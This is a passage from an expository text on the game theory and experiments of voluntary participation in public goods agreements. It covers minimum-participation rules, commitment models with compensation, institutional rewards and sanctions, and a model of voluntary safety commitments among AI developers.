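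Each member gains less from joining when a project needs more people. Let V be the value of the good to each agent, C its total cost, and m the smallest number of participants who would together pay for it. Since m − 1 participants would not pay for it, C is at least (m − 1)V. Each of the m members therefore gains V − C/m, which is at most V/m. If a project needs a hundred participants, each gains at most a hundredth of what the good is worth to them, and no one attends if the cost of attending is even slightly higher than that gain. Dixit and Olson outline a kind of coercion that would restore efficiency. Another possibility is to pay agents to join.

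Hong and Lim (2016), in *Voluntary participation in public goods provision with Coasian bargaining*, had subjects play Dixit and Olson's game in a laboratory. The groups fell short of full efficiency, but by less than the theory predicts, particularly in larger groups. Letting subjects talk before they decided did little to help them coordinate on the efficient outcome, probably because their interests conflicted. Each agent would rather stay out of the agreement while others join, whereas two people choosing between identical contracts only need to pick the same one.

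### Why two agents differ from three

In *Confining the Coase Theorem*, Ellingsen and Paltseva (2016) study negotiations between agents who are free to act as they choose and can contract over any of their actions. With two agents, every equilibrium that meets their consistency requirement is efficient, even if the agents can stay out of the negotiations. With more than two agents and voluntary participation, every such equilibrium is inefficient in some situations. Agents stay out so that they can free-ride on the agreements of others, and the group produces too little of the public good. This can't happen with two agents, because if one stays out, the other has nobody to make an agreement with.

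The result for two agents depends on what an agent gives up when it stays away. *Voluntariness and the Coase Theorem*, an earlier paper (Ellingsen and Paltseva, 2011), describes two families on an island without electricity. A high-quality cable costs 32 and is worth 24 to each family, and a low-quality cable costs 25 and is worth 20 to each. The families would do best to buy the high-quality cable together and gain 8 each.

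But suppose family A refuses to take part in the purchase. Family B can still buy a cable and sell A access, and the two would split the value of that access equally. B would net 24 − 32 + 12 = 4 with the good cable and 20 − 25 + 10 = 5 with the cheap one, so it buys the cheap one. A pays 10 for access worth 20 and gains 10, more than the 8 it would have gained by cooperating.

| | B takes part | B stays out |
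| --- | --- | --- |
| **A takes part** | 8, 8 | 5, 10 |
| **A stays out** | 10, 5 | 0, 0 |

This is a game of chicken, and the only efficient outcome is not an equilibrium. This result depends on a strict definition of staying out, which Ellingsen and Paltseva take from Dixit and Olson. If family A stays out, it can ignore all offers until B has bought a cable, but it cannot make an offer of its own. Ellingsen and Paltseva consider the second condition debatable. Without it, A could refuse to share the cost and then offer B a little money to buy the better cable, since the two families gain 16 in total from that cable and 15 from the cheap one. The outcome would then be efficient, though A would keep most of its advantage.

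### Holding out for the absent agent

Okada's answer to the participation problem is that the agents who turn up can refuse to sign a contract without the others. Suppose Ann stays away in the example with three agents. If Bob and Carol sign without her, the three get 4.6 in total instead of a possible 5.4, so they all have reason to renegotiate. An equal split of the extra 0.8 leaves Ann with 2.47 and the other two with 1.47 each. Bob and Carol can do better by signing nothing and starting again with Ann on equal terms, which would give each agent 1.8. If Ann expects this, she gains nothing by staying away.

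As in Okada's earlier bargaining model, there is some chance after each round that the talks end for good. He proves that if this chance is small enough, there is an efficient equilibrium in which everyone takes part from the first round. In the example, the chance doesn't have to be very small. By holding out, Bob and Carol get 1.8 each if the talks continue and 1 if they end. By signing, they get 1.47 if the talks continue and 1.2 if they end. Holding out is better as long as the chance of the talks ending is below 62.5 per cent.

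Okada assumes that members cannot leave once they have joined and that only one group can form. He also sets aside the equilibrium in which nobody turns up. Another difficulty is that large groups gain little by waiting for one more member. In the bridge example, five agents who wait for the sixth save 0.33 each. If sixty agents share a cost of 100, fifty-nine who wait for the last agent save less than 0.03 each, so they would go ahead without that agent if meeting again had even a small cost.

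### The smallest group worth joining

Agents might also refuse to go ahead when there is no second round of talks to look forward to. Kosfeld, Okada and Riedl (2009), in *Institution Formation in Public Goods Games*, analyse this case and test it with people. Their game has three stages:

1. Each agent says whether it is willing to join an organisation that punishes any member who contributes less than its full endowment.
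2. The willing agents learn how many they are, and each accepts or rejects the organisation. It forms only if all of them accept.
3. Everyone decides how much to contribute to the public good. The organisation can punish members but not outsiders.

The punishment equals whatever the member held back. Let e be the endowment and a the return to each agent from one contributed unit, which is r/n in the notation used for the public goods game earlier. Holding back a unit gains a member 1 − a and costs it 1, so members contribute everything, while outsiders contribute nothing. If the organisation has s members who share a joining cost ε, each member earns ase − ε/s and each outsider earns e + ase. Without an organisation everyone earns e, so joining is worthwhile for the members only if

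$$ase-\frac{\varepsilon}{s}>e$$

The smallest whole number s that satisfies this is the threshold s\*. If there is no joining cost, the condition reduces to s > 1/a. With four agents and an endowment of 20, the payoffs are:

| Members | Member, a = 0.4 | Outsider, a = 0.4 | Member, a = 0.65 | Outsider, a = 0.65 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | – | 20 | – | 20 |
| 1 | 8 | 28 | 13 | 33 |
| 2 | 16 | 36 | 26 | 46 |
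| 3 | 24 | 44 | 39 | 59 |
| 4 | 32 | – | 52 | – |

At a return of 0.4, 1/a is 2.5, so s\* is three. Suppose that willing agents accept any organisation that pays them more than 20. An organisation of three is then stable. If one member withdrew, the other two would earn only 16 each by going ahead, so they would reject the organisation, and the one who withdrew would earn 20 instead of 24. The outsider has no reason to join either, since its payoff would drop from 44 to 32. An organisation of four is not stable, because any member could withdraw, let the other three carry on, and earn 44.

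A joint commitment, which takes effect only if all four agents accept, removes the incentive to stay out by making every agent decisive, as each member of the group of three was. An agent that stays out now gets 20 instead of 44, so it does better to join and earn 32.

In Kosfeld and colleagues' game, no outside rule rejects smaller organisations, so the agents have to reject them themselves. Three willing agents would each have to turn down a payoff of 24 and settle for 20. This can happen in a subgame-perfect equilibrium because a single rejection stops the organisation, so an agent that expects another to reject gets the same payoff whichever way it votes. But if the others accepted, it would regret rejecting. Kosfeld and colleagues show that there are equilibria with every number of members from s\* up to the whole group, and others with no organisation. If they require that an agent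 always strictly loses by deviating, only organisations with exactly s\* members remain.

At a return of 0.65, 1/a is about 1.54, so s\* falls to two. The two members earn 26 each and the two outsiders earn 46 each. A more productive public good therefore leads to a smaller stable organisation, and the group loses more when some agents stay outside. The four agents earn 144 in total at the stable size and 208 if all join, compared with 116 and 128 at the lower return.

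### What people did

Kosfeld and colleagues ran the experiment at the University of Amsterdam with 164 people in groups of four. Each group stayed together for 20 rounds, and each person started every round with 20 points. Eleven groups played with a return of 0.4 and eleven with 0.65. Nineteen control groups played the public goods game with the same returns but could not form an organisation. An organisation cost its members 2 points in total, which lowers the payoffs in the table slightly but leaves s\* at three for the lower return and two for the higher. To keep the decision to join separate from compliance, the experimenters took members' full contributions automatically. They asked people whether they were willing to bind themselves to contribute everything, and didn't mention organisations or institutions in the instructions.

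The groups formed an organisation in 95 of 220 rounds at the lower return and in 132 of 220 at the higher one. About 75 per cent of these organisations included all four people (79 of the 95 and 90 of the 132). The strict equilibrium predicted organisations of three people at the lower return and two at the higher one.

People formed these large organisations deliberately, not because too many happened to volunteer. On average, people who were willing to join put the chance that everybody else was willing too at 65 per cent at the lower return and 61 per cent at the higher one. They put the chance that exactly s\* people were willing much lower, at 22 and 12 per cent. When someone did stay out, the others usually called the organisation off. The table shows how often willing people went ahead.

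| Number willing | Went ahead, a = 0.4 | Went ahead, a = 0.65 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0% | 28% |
| 2 | 3% | 38% |
| 3 | 23% | 37% |
| 4 | 69% | 91% |

The 69 per cent reflects slow learning. In the last five rounds, groups with four willing people went ahead 94 per cent of the time at the lower return.

At a return of 0.4, being able to form an organisation more than doubled average contributions, from 5.0 points to 10.6. In the last round, the control groups contributed only 0.7 points, while groups with the option to form an organisation still contributed 11. At a return of 0.65, the averages were 12.4 points in the control groups and 14.1 in groups with the option. The control groups already contributed a lot at this return, so the difference was small enough that it could easily be due to chance. Failing to form an organisation may also lower contributions. At the higher return, people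 contributed 8.5 points in rounds without an organisation, compared with 12.4 in the control groups, although the evidence for this difference is only marginal.

### Why people turn down a profitable agreement

Kosfeld and colleagues explain the rejections by a dislike of unequal payoffs. They use a model by Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt in which a person who earns less than others loses utility equal to a weight α times the average amount by which the others are ahead. In an organisation of three with a return of 0.4, each member earns 23.33 after the joining cost, and the outsider earns 20.67 more. Averaged over the three other people, that gap is 6.89, so the member's utility is 23.33 − 6.89α. This is below the 20 from having no organisation if α is greater than 0.48. Someone only moderately bothered by the outsider's advantage would therefore vote no.

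At a return of 0.65 the outsider is ahead by the same amount but each member earns 38.33, so α has to exceed 2.66. (Kosfeld and colleagues give 2.23, which their formula yields for a return of 0.6.) This higher threshold fits the finding that people accepted organisations more often at the higher return. But someone with such a high α would mind being one point behind more than two and a half times as much as losing a point. It seems unlikely that enough people felt this way to block 63 per cent of the three-member organisations, even though one of the three members was enough to block each.

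Members can also reject an organisation to discipline the person who stays out. At the lower return, a member gives up 3.33 points by rejecting an organisation of three, if nobody then contributes. If this brings the fourth person back, the member earns 31.5 in the next round instead of 23.33, which more than recovers the loss. At the higher return, recovering the loss takes two rounds. An earlier version of the study, Kosfeld, Okada and Riedl (2006), describes four groups in which this seems to have happened. In each group, one person stopped joining, and the other three rejected the smaller organisation and cut their contributions. In three of the groups, that person rejoined in the next round. In the fourth, this happened in the last round, so the person had no chance to rejoin.

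The two explanations are hard to separate when the same four people meet 20 times. In *Not It*, McEvoy reshuffled people every round, which gave them much less opportunity to discipline each other. Members of ten-person groups decided one by one whether to join a coalition, and a screen showed how many had joined so far. The coalition needed a minimum number of members, set at the smallest number for which contributing was profitable. In theory, people should rush to opt out first, and the last ones left should join because the coalition now depends on them.

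When a coalition needed at least three members, one formed in 96 per cent of trials. When it needed six and contributing cost more, one formed in only 62 per cent, and in most groups the first decisions were to opt out. Every failure occurred because too many people opted out of a coalition that would have benefited them. They could see how many others had joined or declined, so poor coordination doesn't explain the failures well. A wish to discipline free riders probably doesn't either, which suggests that some people would rather go without a public good than pay for it while others free-ride.

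### Minimum-participation rules

People who would reject a partial agreement anyway might do better to set a minimum level of participation in advance, as many treaties do. The Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases required ratification by 55 parties that accounted for at least 55 per cent of 1990 emissions. The convention protecting the marine environment of the North-East Atlantic required all 13 parties to ratify. Evolutionary models of group commitments also use such thresholds.

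A minimum membership requirement protects people who join from paying for a project that fails. *Participation and the provision of discrete public goods* (Palfrey and Rosenthal, 1984) models this protection as a refund. Each person can make a fixed contribution to a public good that is provided only if enough people contribute. With a refund, contributors get their money back if too few do. When people randomise, each equilibrium without a refund has a counterpart with a refund in which the expected number of contributors is higher. But a refund also adds equilibria in which the project fails. If three contributors are needed and only one comes forward, that person has no reason to withdraw because the contribution will be refunded. Under both rules, there is an equilibrium in which exactly the efficient number of people contribute.

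In *The Endogenous Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods* (McEvoy, Cherry and Stranlund, 2011), groups of six first voted on the minimum number of members a coalition needed, and the most popular number won. Each person then decided whether to join, while seeing a running count of members. Everyone started with 10, which members gave up as their contribution. In the basic version, each contribution was worth 4.5 to each person in the group. In one condition all six contributions counted, so the group did best if everyone joined. In another only the first three counted, so the group did best if three people joined and the rest benefited without contributing.

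Before people know who will end up paying, they should vote for the efficient number in both conditions. When six was efficient, it received 61 per cent of the votes and won 72 per cent of the ballots, and the full coalition formed in a clear majority of trials. When three was efficient, it received only 43 per cent of the votes, while six received 27 per cent. The efficient coalition formed in 23 per cent of trials and the wasteful six-member coalition in 18 per cent. Even when a group had chosen three as its minimum, the efficient coalition formed only about half the time, and some of the people who blocked it had voted for three.

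Someone who expects to be one of three paying members loses nothing by voting for six instead, and a six-member agreement removes the free riders. With three members, each member earns 10 + 13.5 − 10 = 13.5 and each outsider earns 23.5. With six, everyone earns 13.5, so the extra members each give up 10 without benefiting anyone. McEvoy and colleagues had only six groups in each condition, so the percentages are rough, but the pattern matches the rejections in Amsterdam. A minimum-participation rule works well when it requires everyone to join. When efficiency requires some people to stay out, the rule can set how many should pay, but some people still have to accept paying while others don't.

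The terms of an agreement also affect who joins. Dannenberg, Lange and Sturm, in *On the Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods*, found that few people joined a coalition whose rules told members to contribute whatever was best for the coalition as a whole. Asking less of members did not attract more of them, contrary to theory. More people joined when each member could propose a minimum contribution and the lowest proposal became binding for all, which gave every member a veto over a higher minimum. Some people still stayed out, and members then proposed less than they might have. When everyone had to take part in setting the minimum, groups often came close to the efficient level.

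## Agreements with compensation: honest partners, false committers and free riders

In Kosfeld and colleagues' experiment, nobody could break a commitment because the experimenters collected members' contributions automatically. Most agreements are less secure, because one party makes the effort to arrange the agreement and the other may sign it and then defect, leaving the first to claim compensation. Researchers have used several evolutionary models to study whether agents who arrange such agreements can survive among agents who exploit them.

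In an early version, *The Emergence of Commitments and Cooperation* (Han, Pereira and Santos, 2012) lets an agent propose an agreement to cooperate before a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. The proposer pays ε to arrange it, which is the joining cost from earlier sections except that the proposer bears it alone. If the other agent declines, the proposer refuses to play and neither gets anything from the game. If the other agent accepts and then defects, it owes the proposer compensation of δ. When two proposers meet, only one has to make the offer, so each pays ε/2 on average.

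With ε = 0.05, δ = 4 and fairly strong imitation (β = 1), the population consisted entirely of proposers 77 per cent of the time and entirely of unconditional defectors 19 per cent of the time. Proposers were still the most common type in simulations with mutation rates as high as one in ten.

But this model had no agent that cooperates only when someone else has arranged an agreement. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2013), in *Good Agreements Make Good Friends*, added one, which gives five types:

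- A proposer offers an agreement, pays to arrange it, and cooperates if the other agent accepts.
- An unconditional cooperator accepts every proposal and always cooperates, but never proposes.
- An unconditional defector declines every proposal and defects whenever it plays.
- A false committer accepts proposals and then defects.
- A free rider accepts proposals and honours them, but never proposes, and defects when nobody else has proposed.

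With the prisoner's dilemma payoffs used so far (2, 1, 0 and −1), the agent choosing the row earns:

| | Proposer | Cooperator | Defector | False committer | Free rider |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Proposer** | 1 − ε/2 | 1 − ε | 0 | δ − 1 − ε | 1 − ε |
| **Cooperator** | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| **Defector** | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **False committer** | 2 − δ | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Free rider** | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

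Defectors, false committers and free riders all earn 0 among themselves, because none proposes an agreement and all defect without one. They differ only in how they respond to a proposer.

### How large the compensation must be, and how cheap the agreement

Risk dominance shows when proposers can hold their own against each of these types. Against false committers, they need

$$\left(1-\frac{\varepsilon}{2}\right)+(\delta-1-\varepsilon)>(2-\delta)+0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \delta>1+\frac{3\varepsilon}{4}$$

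The compensation must exceed 1 + 3ε/4, where 1 is what an agent gives up by cooperating. More generally, if an agent gives up c by cooperating and the other agent gains b, the compensation must exceed c + 3ε/4. The compensation appears on both sides of the inequality because it makes the false committer poorer and the proposer richer. When c = 1, a fine paid to someone other than the proposer would have to exceed 2 + 3ε/2, twice as much.

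Proposers do well against unconditional defectors as long as ε is below 2, because they refuse to play and so lose nothing. (In the 2012 version they paid ε even when the other agent declined, and the limit was 2/3.) Free riders are more of a problem. A free rider gets 1 from a proposer, who gets only 1 − ε. Proposers can make up for this only through what they earn with each other, since two free riders who meet both defect. The condition is

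$$\left(1-\frac{\varepsilon}{2}\right)+(1-\varepsilon)>1+0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \varepsilon<\frac{2}{3}$$

or ε < 2(b − c)/3 in general.

Han and colleagues set ε = 0.25 and δ = 4, which meets both conditions, since the compensation has to exceed only 1.19. In a population split equally between proposers and false committers, proposers average 1.81 and false committers −1. In an equal split with free riders, proposers lead by much less, averaging 0.81 to the free riders' 0.5.

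Unconditional cooperators always do better than proposers, because they accept agreements without ever paying for one. They can therefore replace proposers, and once they have, any of the three defecting types can exploit them. Proposers then spread among the defectors, and the cycle repeats. With 100 agents and β = 0.1, the population consists of proposers about 68 per cent of the time, unconditional cooperators about 5 per cent, and defecting types the other 27 per cent.

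As with any penalty, the effect depends on the average amount collected, so a compensation of 4 is enough in this example if proposers collect it at least 30 per cent of the time.

### Why raising the compensation stops helping

The condition for proposers to survive free riders doesn't include the compensation, δ, because a free rider never breaks an agreement and so never owes any. In the example, raising δ from 4 to any larger amount increases the proposers' share of the time from 68 per cent to at most 70 per cent. Cutting the cost of arranging an agreement from 0.25 to 0.05 raises their share to 81 per cent.

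Han and colleagues find the same pattern across a wide range of values. Once the compensation is large enough to deter false committers, increasing it further achieves very little. If ε rises above its limit, free riders and unconditional defectors take over.

They compare proposers with costly punishers, who propose nothing, cooperate with everyone, and pay ε to impose a loss of δ on anyone who defects. When ε is about 0.05, punishers need a δ of about 14 to reach the level of cooperation that proposers achieve with much smaller compensation. But when both ε and δ are large, punishers do better than proposers, because they can still punish free riders who defect when there is no agreement.

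One remedy is for proposers to require partners to share the cost of arranging the agreement. An agent who accepts then also pays ε/2, and one who refuses to pay can't play. This raises the limit on ε from 2/3 to 2 and lowers the required compensation to 1 + ε/4. However, the requirement is slightly counterproductive when that cost is close to zero, because it drives away partners who would have cooperated.

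In all these models, the proposer can refuse to play before an agreement has formed. Letting agents leave after they have committed has a very different effect. Song and Han find that it makes agents more willing to accept a commitment. But if arranging commitments has any cost and compliance isn't rewarded, agents mostly leave and cooperation falls to nearly zero.

### Combining agreements with punishment

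Because punishment reaches free riders and agreements protect proposers from defectors, Han and Lenaerts (2016), in *A synergy of costly punishment and commitment in cooperation dilemmas*, combine the two. Their agent proposes an agreement with probability q. Otherwise it cooperates without one and punishes the other agent for defecting. If arranging an agreement costs the same as punishing, and compensation equals the punishment, this agent is risk dominant over free riders when

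$$(1-q)\,\delta>2c+\varepsilon-q\left(b+c-\varepsilon+\frac{q\varepsilon}{2}\right)$$

An agent who always proposes has q = 1, so δ drops out of the condition. For any smaller q, a large enough δ satisfies it. When ε = 0.75, which is too high for pure proposers in the standard dilemma, an agent who proposes half the time can hold off free riders if δ exceeds about 3.1.

Proposing part of the time also helps punishers become established. A lone punisher among defectors loses 1 in every game and loses more by punishing. When it proposes, the defectors decline and no game takes place, so proposing half the time halves its losses.

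At ε = 0.75 and penalties of 5, 10 or 15, Han and Lenaerts find that the mixed strategy is more common than either pure strategy for a wide range of q, and in some settings more than twice as common as the better pure strategy. The improvement is greatest when agreements are expensive, and the best mix contains more punishment as penalties grow.

These results assume that only cooperators punish. In experiments, however, some defectors punish cooperators, which is called antisocial punishment. Han (2016), in *Emergence of Social Punishment and Cooperation through Prior Commitments*, adds such agents and calculates how often the population cooperates under 10,000 randomly chosen combinations of benefits, costs and penalties.

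| Options available | Average cooperation | Combinations with cooperation above 50% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Punishment only | 8% | 0% |
| Agreements only | 41% | 45% |
| Both | 65% | 75% |

With punishment alone, cooperators can't spread among antisocial punishers, who exploit them and then punish them for having cooperated. Proposers can, because they refuse to play with anyone who declines an agreement, and anyone who accepts one can be penalised only for breaking it. Agents who cooperate and punish defectors then replace the proposers, since they accept agreements but never pay to arrange them. In one of Han's examples, these punishers make up the population 66 per cent of the time and proposers only 12 per cent, but the punishers would rarely be in the majority without the proposers.

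### Refundable deposits

A deposit secures compliance in advance, so nobody has to collect compensation from a false committer afterwards. *Commitment to cooperation and peer punishment* (Sasaki, Okada and colleagues, 2015) also uses the deposit to make agents punish. Agents who commit pay a deposit to a neutral institution and get it back only if they cooperate and punish both defectors and agents who declined to commit.

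Deposits can be compared with pool punishment, in which agents pay into a common fund for enforcement, much as taxpayers fund a police force. Contributors to the fund pay even if nobody misbehaves, whereas deposits cost nothing when everyone complies, because the institution returns them and has nobody to punish. In a very large population where strategies spread if they earn more than average, agents who pay deposits therefore displace those who pay into the fund. The outcome still depends on the initial mix of strategies. With the payoffs in the main example, about 65 per cent of starting populations end up with everyone committing, and the rest with everyone defecting.

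This scheme solves the free-rider problem by punishing agents who decline to commit, so commitment is no longer voluntary in the sense of the earlier models. Even an unconditional cooperator, who harms nobody, is punished for not committing. The scheme also requires agents to see what others have done, including whether they have punished. While everyone complies, nobody can tell which cooperators would fail to punish a defector. These agents earn as much as the others and can become more common by chance, until too few agents remain who would punish defectors.

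### Groups that go ahead only if enough members sign

In larger groups, proposers must also decide how many members need to commit. Han, Pereira and Lenaerts (2017), in *Evolution of Commitment and Level of Participation in Public Goods Games*, study proposers who take part in a public goods game only if at least F members of the group, including the proposers, have committed. If fewer commit, nobody gets anything. The proposers in a group share the cost ε, and false committers pay compensation. The population contains proposers for every possible value of F, as well as the other four types.

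With n agents in a group, a contribution of c and a multiplication factor of r, proposers are risk dominant over unconditional defectors if

$$\varepsilon\le\frac{r+F-n-1}{H_n-H_{F-1}}\,c, \qquad H_k=1+\frac12+\dots+\frac1k$$

with H₀ = 0. The right-hand side is positive only if F is greater than n + 1 − r. To see why, consider groups that contain only proposers and defectors. Whenever such a group goes ahead, its members receive the same amount from the pot as the outsiders, but have also paid c. There are n − F + 1 group compositions in which this happens, from F proposers up to n. The proposers' only advantage is that a full group of proposers produces rc for each of them, while a full group of defectors produces nothing. So r has to exceed n − F + 1, with enough left over to cover the cost of arranging the agreement.

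This rule calls for much larger memberships than profitability does. As the previous section showed, joining can pay once the number of members exceeds n/r. For groups of five and a small ε, the two minimums are:

| Multiplication factor r | Smallest profitable membership | Smallest F that holds off defectors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 3 | 5 |

The difference arises because agents in these models copy whoever earns more. When r = 4, two members who go ahead each make a net profit of 0.6 after contributing 1, but the three outsiders get 1.6 each, so defection spreads. Proposers who refuse such deals give up a small profit and prevent defectors from making a larger one. In Kosfeld and colleagues' experiment, people also turned down many profitable agreements that would have left someone outside.

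Free riders set a separate limit on the cost of arranging an agreement, ε ≤ c(r − 1)/Hₙ, which doesn't depend on the number of signatures required (F) or the compensation (δ). Requiring more signatures doesn't deter free riders, because they always sign. Han and colleagues find that the most successful F rises when the public good is less productive or agreements cost more to arrange, and hardly changes with δ. In groups of five, cooperation prevails more than half the time only if ε is below about 0.25 to 0.3.

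When an agreement lasts for several rounds, proposers can either end it and claim compensation as soon as someone breaks it, or carry on if enough members are still contributing. When r = 3, the most successful proposers require four signatures at the start. They can tolerate fewer than four contributors if the agreement lasts fewer than ten rounds, but if it lasts more than about forty, they must require all four to keep contributing.

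### Safety commitments among AI developers

In all these games, cooperation is the best outcome for the group. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) studies a case where regulators may not know which behaviour to encourage. Two developers race to build an AI system, and the winner gets a large prize. In every round, each developer either takes safety precautions or skips them. Precautions cost money and slow development down. If the winner has skipped them, a disaster may wipe out everything it has gained.

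In the main example, skipping precautions makes a developer 1.5 times as fast, and the prize is worth 100 for each round that a safe developer would need. Suppose the risk of disaster is 60 per cent. Ignoring the cost of precautions and the small income earned along the way, the payoffs per round to the developer choosing the row are:

| | Other is safe | Other is unsafe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Safe** | 50 | 0 |
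| **Unsafe** | 60 | 30 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma in which skipping precautions counts as defecting. At a risk of 10 per cent, two unsafe developers would earn 67.5 each, compared with 50 each if both were safe. In the model, developers choose what is better for them when the risk is below one third (unsafe development) or above 78 per cent (safe development). Between those levels, both would be better off developing safely, but imitation leads them to develop unsafely.

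Punishing all unsafe development helps in the middle zone, but if punishment is effective and burdens the punisher little, it also suppresses risk-taking in the low-risk zone. Han and colleagues call this over-regulation. As an alternative, they let the two developers agree to develop safely. The agreement takes effect only if both accept. If one of them breaks it, either the other developer or an institution slows the violator down. Developers who decline to sign face no sanction.

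In the low-risk zone, developers who don't sign and skip precautions come to dominate. In the lower part of the middle zone, the successful strategy is to sign, punish violations, and skip precautions if the other developer doesn't sign. In the upper part of the middle zone and in the high-risk zone, most developers take precautions without signing.

The payoffs explain how the agreement can work without sanctions on outsiders. A developer who refuses to sign faces an unsafe rival and gets 30 instead of the 60 it could have got against a safe one. Two signatories get 50 each. At a risk of 10 per cent, two outsiders get 67.5 each, so it is better not to sign. Signing is therefore better only when safety is better for both developers, which is when the risk is above one third. The sanction is still needed to deter false committers, who become more common when punishing slows the punisher as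 much as the violator. The results are similar when an institution imposes the sanction.

The favourable result for low-risk races depends on whose losses count. In this model, the risk-taker loses its own gains in a disaster and nobody else is harmed, so "socially beneficial" means beneficial to the developers. If disasters also harmed the public, unsafe development would be best for society over a smaller range of risks, but developers would still decide whether to sign based only on their own payoffs.

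Han and colleagues argue that regulators wouldn't need to estimate the risk, which is hard early in the life of a technology. However, the developers in the model find the right strategy over many races, by copying others who have done better. Developers in a single race with an unknown risk would have no such record to learn from. They would also need to be able to tell whether a rival was taking the precautions it had promised.

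The restriction to two developers also matters, because in a race of three, two could sign and slow down while the third went ahead and won the prize. Han and colleagues expect their conclusions to carry over to larger races, but leave agreements among more than two developers to future work.

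## Rewards and sanctions from an institution

Agents who enforce their own agreements have to arrange them, pay for them and collect compensation when a partner defects. An institution, such as a regulator or a trade association, can enforce the agreements instead. It can also pay agents for keeping a commitment, or just for agreeing to join one. Han compares these ways of spending an institution's money in the one-shot prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 2, 1, 0 and −1.

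### Eight strategies

A commitment to cooperate forms only if both agents accept it, and they then split the joining cost ε. If either declines, they play without a commitment and neither incurs the cost. A strategy combines three binary decisions about joining and acting, so there are eight strategies.

| Strategy | Joins? | With a commitment | Without one |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unconditional cooperator | Yes | Cooperates | Cooperates |
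| Conditional cooperator | Yes | Cooperates | Defects |
| False committer (two versions) | Yes | Defects | Cooperates or defects |
| Non-joining cooperator (two versions) | No | Cooperates or defects | Cooperates |
| Non-joining defector (two versions) | No | Cooperates or defects | Defects |

The two versions of each non-joiner behave identically, because a non-joiner never finds itself in a commitment unless it joins by mistake.

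The institution has an incentive budget of u per agent. Under a reward policy, every agent that complies with a commitment receives u. Under a sanction policy, every agent that breaks a commitment loses u. If no commitment forms, the institution does nothing. The institution can also use the budget to pay agents to join, which is discussed later.

### What each policy can hold off

The key strategy is the conditional cooperator, which cooperates only when protected by a commitment. Its main threats are false committers, which here defect whether or not a commitment is in place, and defectors who never join one.

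| Payoff to | Reward policy | Sanction policy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Conditional cooperator, meeting another | 1 − ε/2 + u | 1 − ε/2 |
| Conditional cooperator, meeting a false committer | −1 − ε/2 + u | −1 − ε/2 |
| False committer, meeting a conditional cooperator | 2 − ε/2 | 2 − ε/2 − u |
| False committer, meeting another | −ε/2 | −ε/2 − u |

Any meeting with a non-joining defector pays both sides 0, because no commitment forms and both defect.

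Conditional cooperators are risk dominant over false committers if their two payoffs add up to more than the false committers' two. Under a reward, this means

$$\left(1-\frac{\varepsilon}{2}+u\right)+\left(-1-\frac{\varepsilon}{2}+u\right)>\left(2-\frac{\varepsilon}{2}\right)-\frac{\varepsilon}{2}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad u>1$$

A sanction removes u from the left-hand side and subtracts 2u from the right, which again gives u > 1. The joining cost appears on both sides, so it cancels out. A reward and a sanction of the same size therefore deter false committers equally well.

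Against non-joining defectors they are not. Three of the four payoffs are 0, so everything depends on what two conditional cooperators earn together:

$$\text{reward: } 1-\frac{\varepsilon}{2}+u>0 \;\Rightarrow\; \varepsilon<2(u+1), \qquad \text{sanction: } 1-\frac{\varepsilon}{2}>0 \;\Rightarrow\; \varepsilon<2$$

With u = 2, conditional cooperators can bear a joining cost of up to 6 under a reward but only 2 under a sanction. If u were 10, the limit would be 22 under a reward but still 2 under a sanction, because a reward makes joining more attractive, while sanctions never affect those who stay out.

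A large enough reward can make unconditional cooperators, who would cooperate even without a commitment, risk dominant against defectors who don't join, which no sanction can do. An unconditional cooperator earns −1 against such a defector, who earns 2, but unconditional cooperators earn enough among themselves to be risk dominant if ε < 2(u − 2).

### Where rewards work better, and where they don't

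Han simulated populations of 100 agents and found that rewards generally produce more cooperation than sanctions, except when the budget and the joining cost are both low. The share of time in which everyone cooperates, with β = 0.1, shows how much the difference varies:

| Budget u | Joining cost ε | Reward | Sanction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1 | 90% | 61% |
| 2 | 3 | 78% | 4% |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 15% | 17% |

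In the second row, the joining cost is above the sanction policy's limit of 2, and cooperation collapses.

The third row is the exception. A budget of 0.5 is too small to deter false committers, so they displace conditional cooperators under both policies. Cooperation can recover only if non-joining defectors then displace the false committers, since conditional cooperators can spread among non-joiners but not among false committers. A sanction speeds up this second displacement because two false committers lose 0.55 each, while two non-joiners lose nothing. Under the reward, false committers lose only their 0.05 share of the joining cost, so they last longer and make up the population 38 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent under the sanction. With a higher joining cost, false committers lose more even without a sanction, and rewards do better again.

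People may respond to fines and rewards differently from the agents in Han's model. *Exit, Punishment and Rewards in Commons Dilemmas* (2013) reports an experiment in which fines raised cooperation strongly, even though they were too small to make cooperating the more profitable choice. Rewards on their own raised it only slightly. One possible explanation in the paper is that a fine draws attention to misbehaviour, an effect missing from models where agents only compare payoffs. But the fines didn't depend on a prior commitment, so the experiment doesn't test the main weakness of sanctions in Han's model.

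### Paying agents to join

The institution can use a share γ of its budget to reward agents for being willing to join, rather than spending everything on compliance. That leaves (1 − γ)u for rewarding compliance or punishing violations. Han finds that this split can raise cooperation considerably under both policies.

For this to help under a reward policy, the joining payment has to go to every willing agent, including those whose partner declines. If the institution paid only when a commitment formed, a complier would receive γu for joining and (1 − γ)u for complying, which adds up to the same u as before. Only false committers would gain. When the institution pays for willingness alone, the limits on the joining cost become

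$$\text{reward: } \varepsilon<2(1+u+\gamma u), \qquad \text{sanction: } \varepsilon<2(1+2\gamma u)$$

With u = 2 and γ = 0.25, the limit rises from 2 to 4 under a sanction and from 6 to 7 under a reward. The payment also helps conditional cooperators start spreading. A lone joiner among defectors would otherwise earn 0 like everyone else and could spread only by chance, but the payment gives it 0.5 from the first meeting. At a joining cost of 1, spending a quarter of the budget this way increases cooperation under the sanction policy from 61 to about 86 per cent.

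However, false committers collect the joining payment too. It cancels out of the comparison between them and conditional cooperators, and the money left for compliance has to do all the deterring:

$$(1-\gamma)u>1, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \gamma<1-\frac{1}{u}$$

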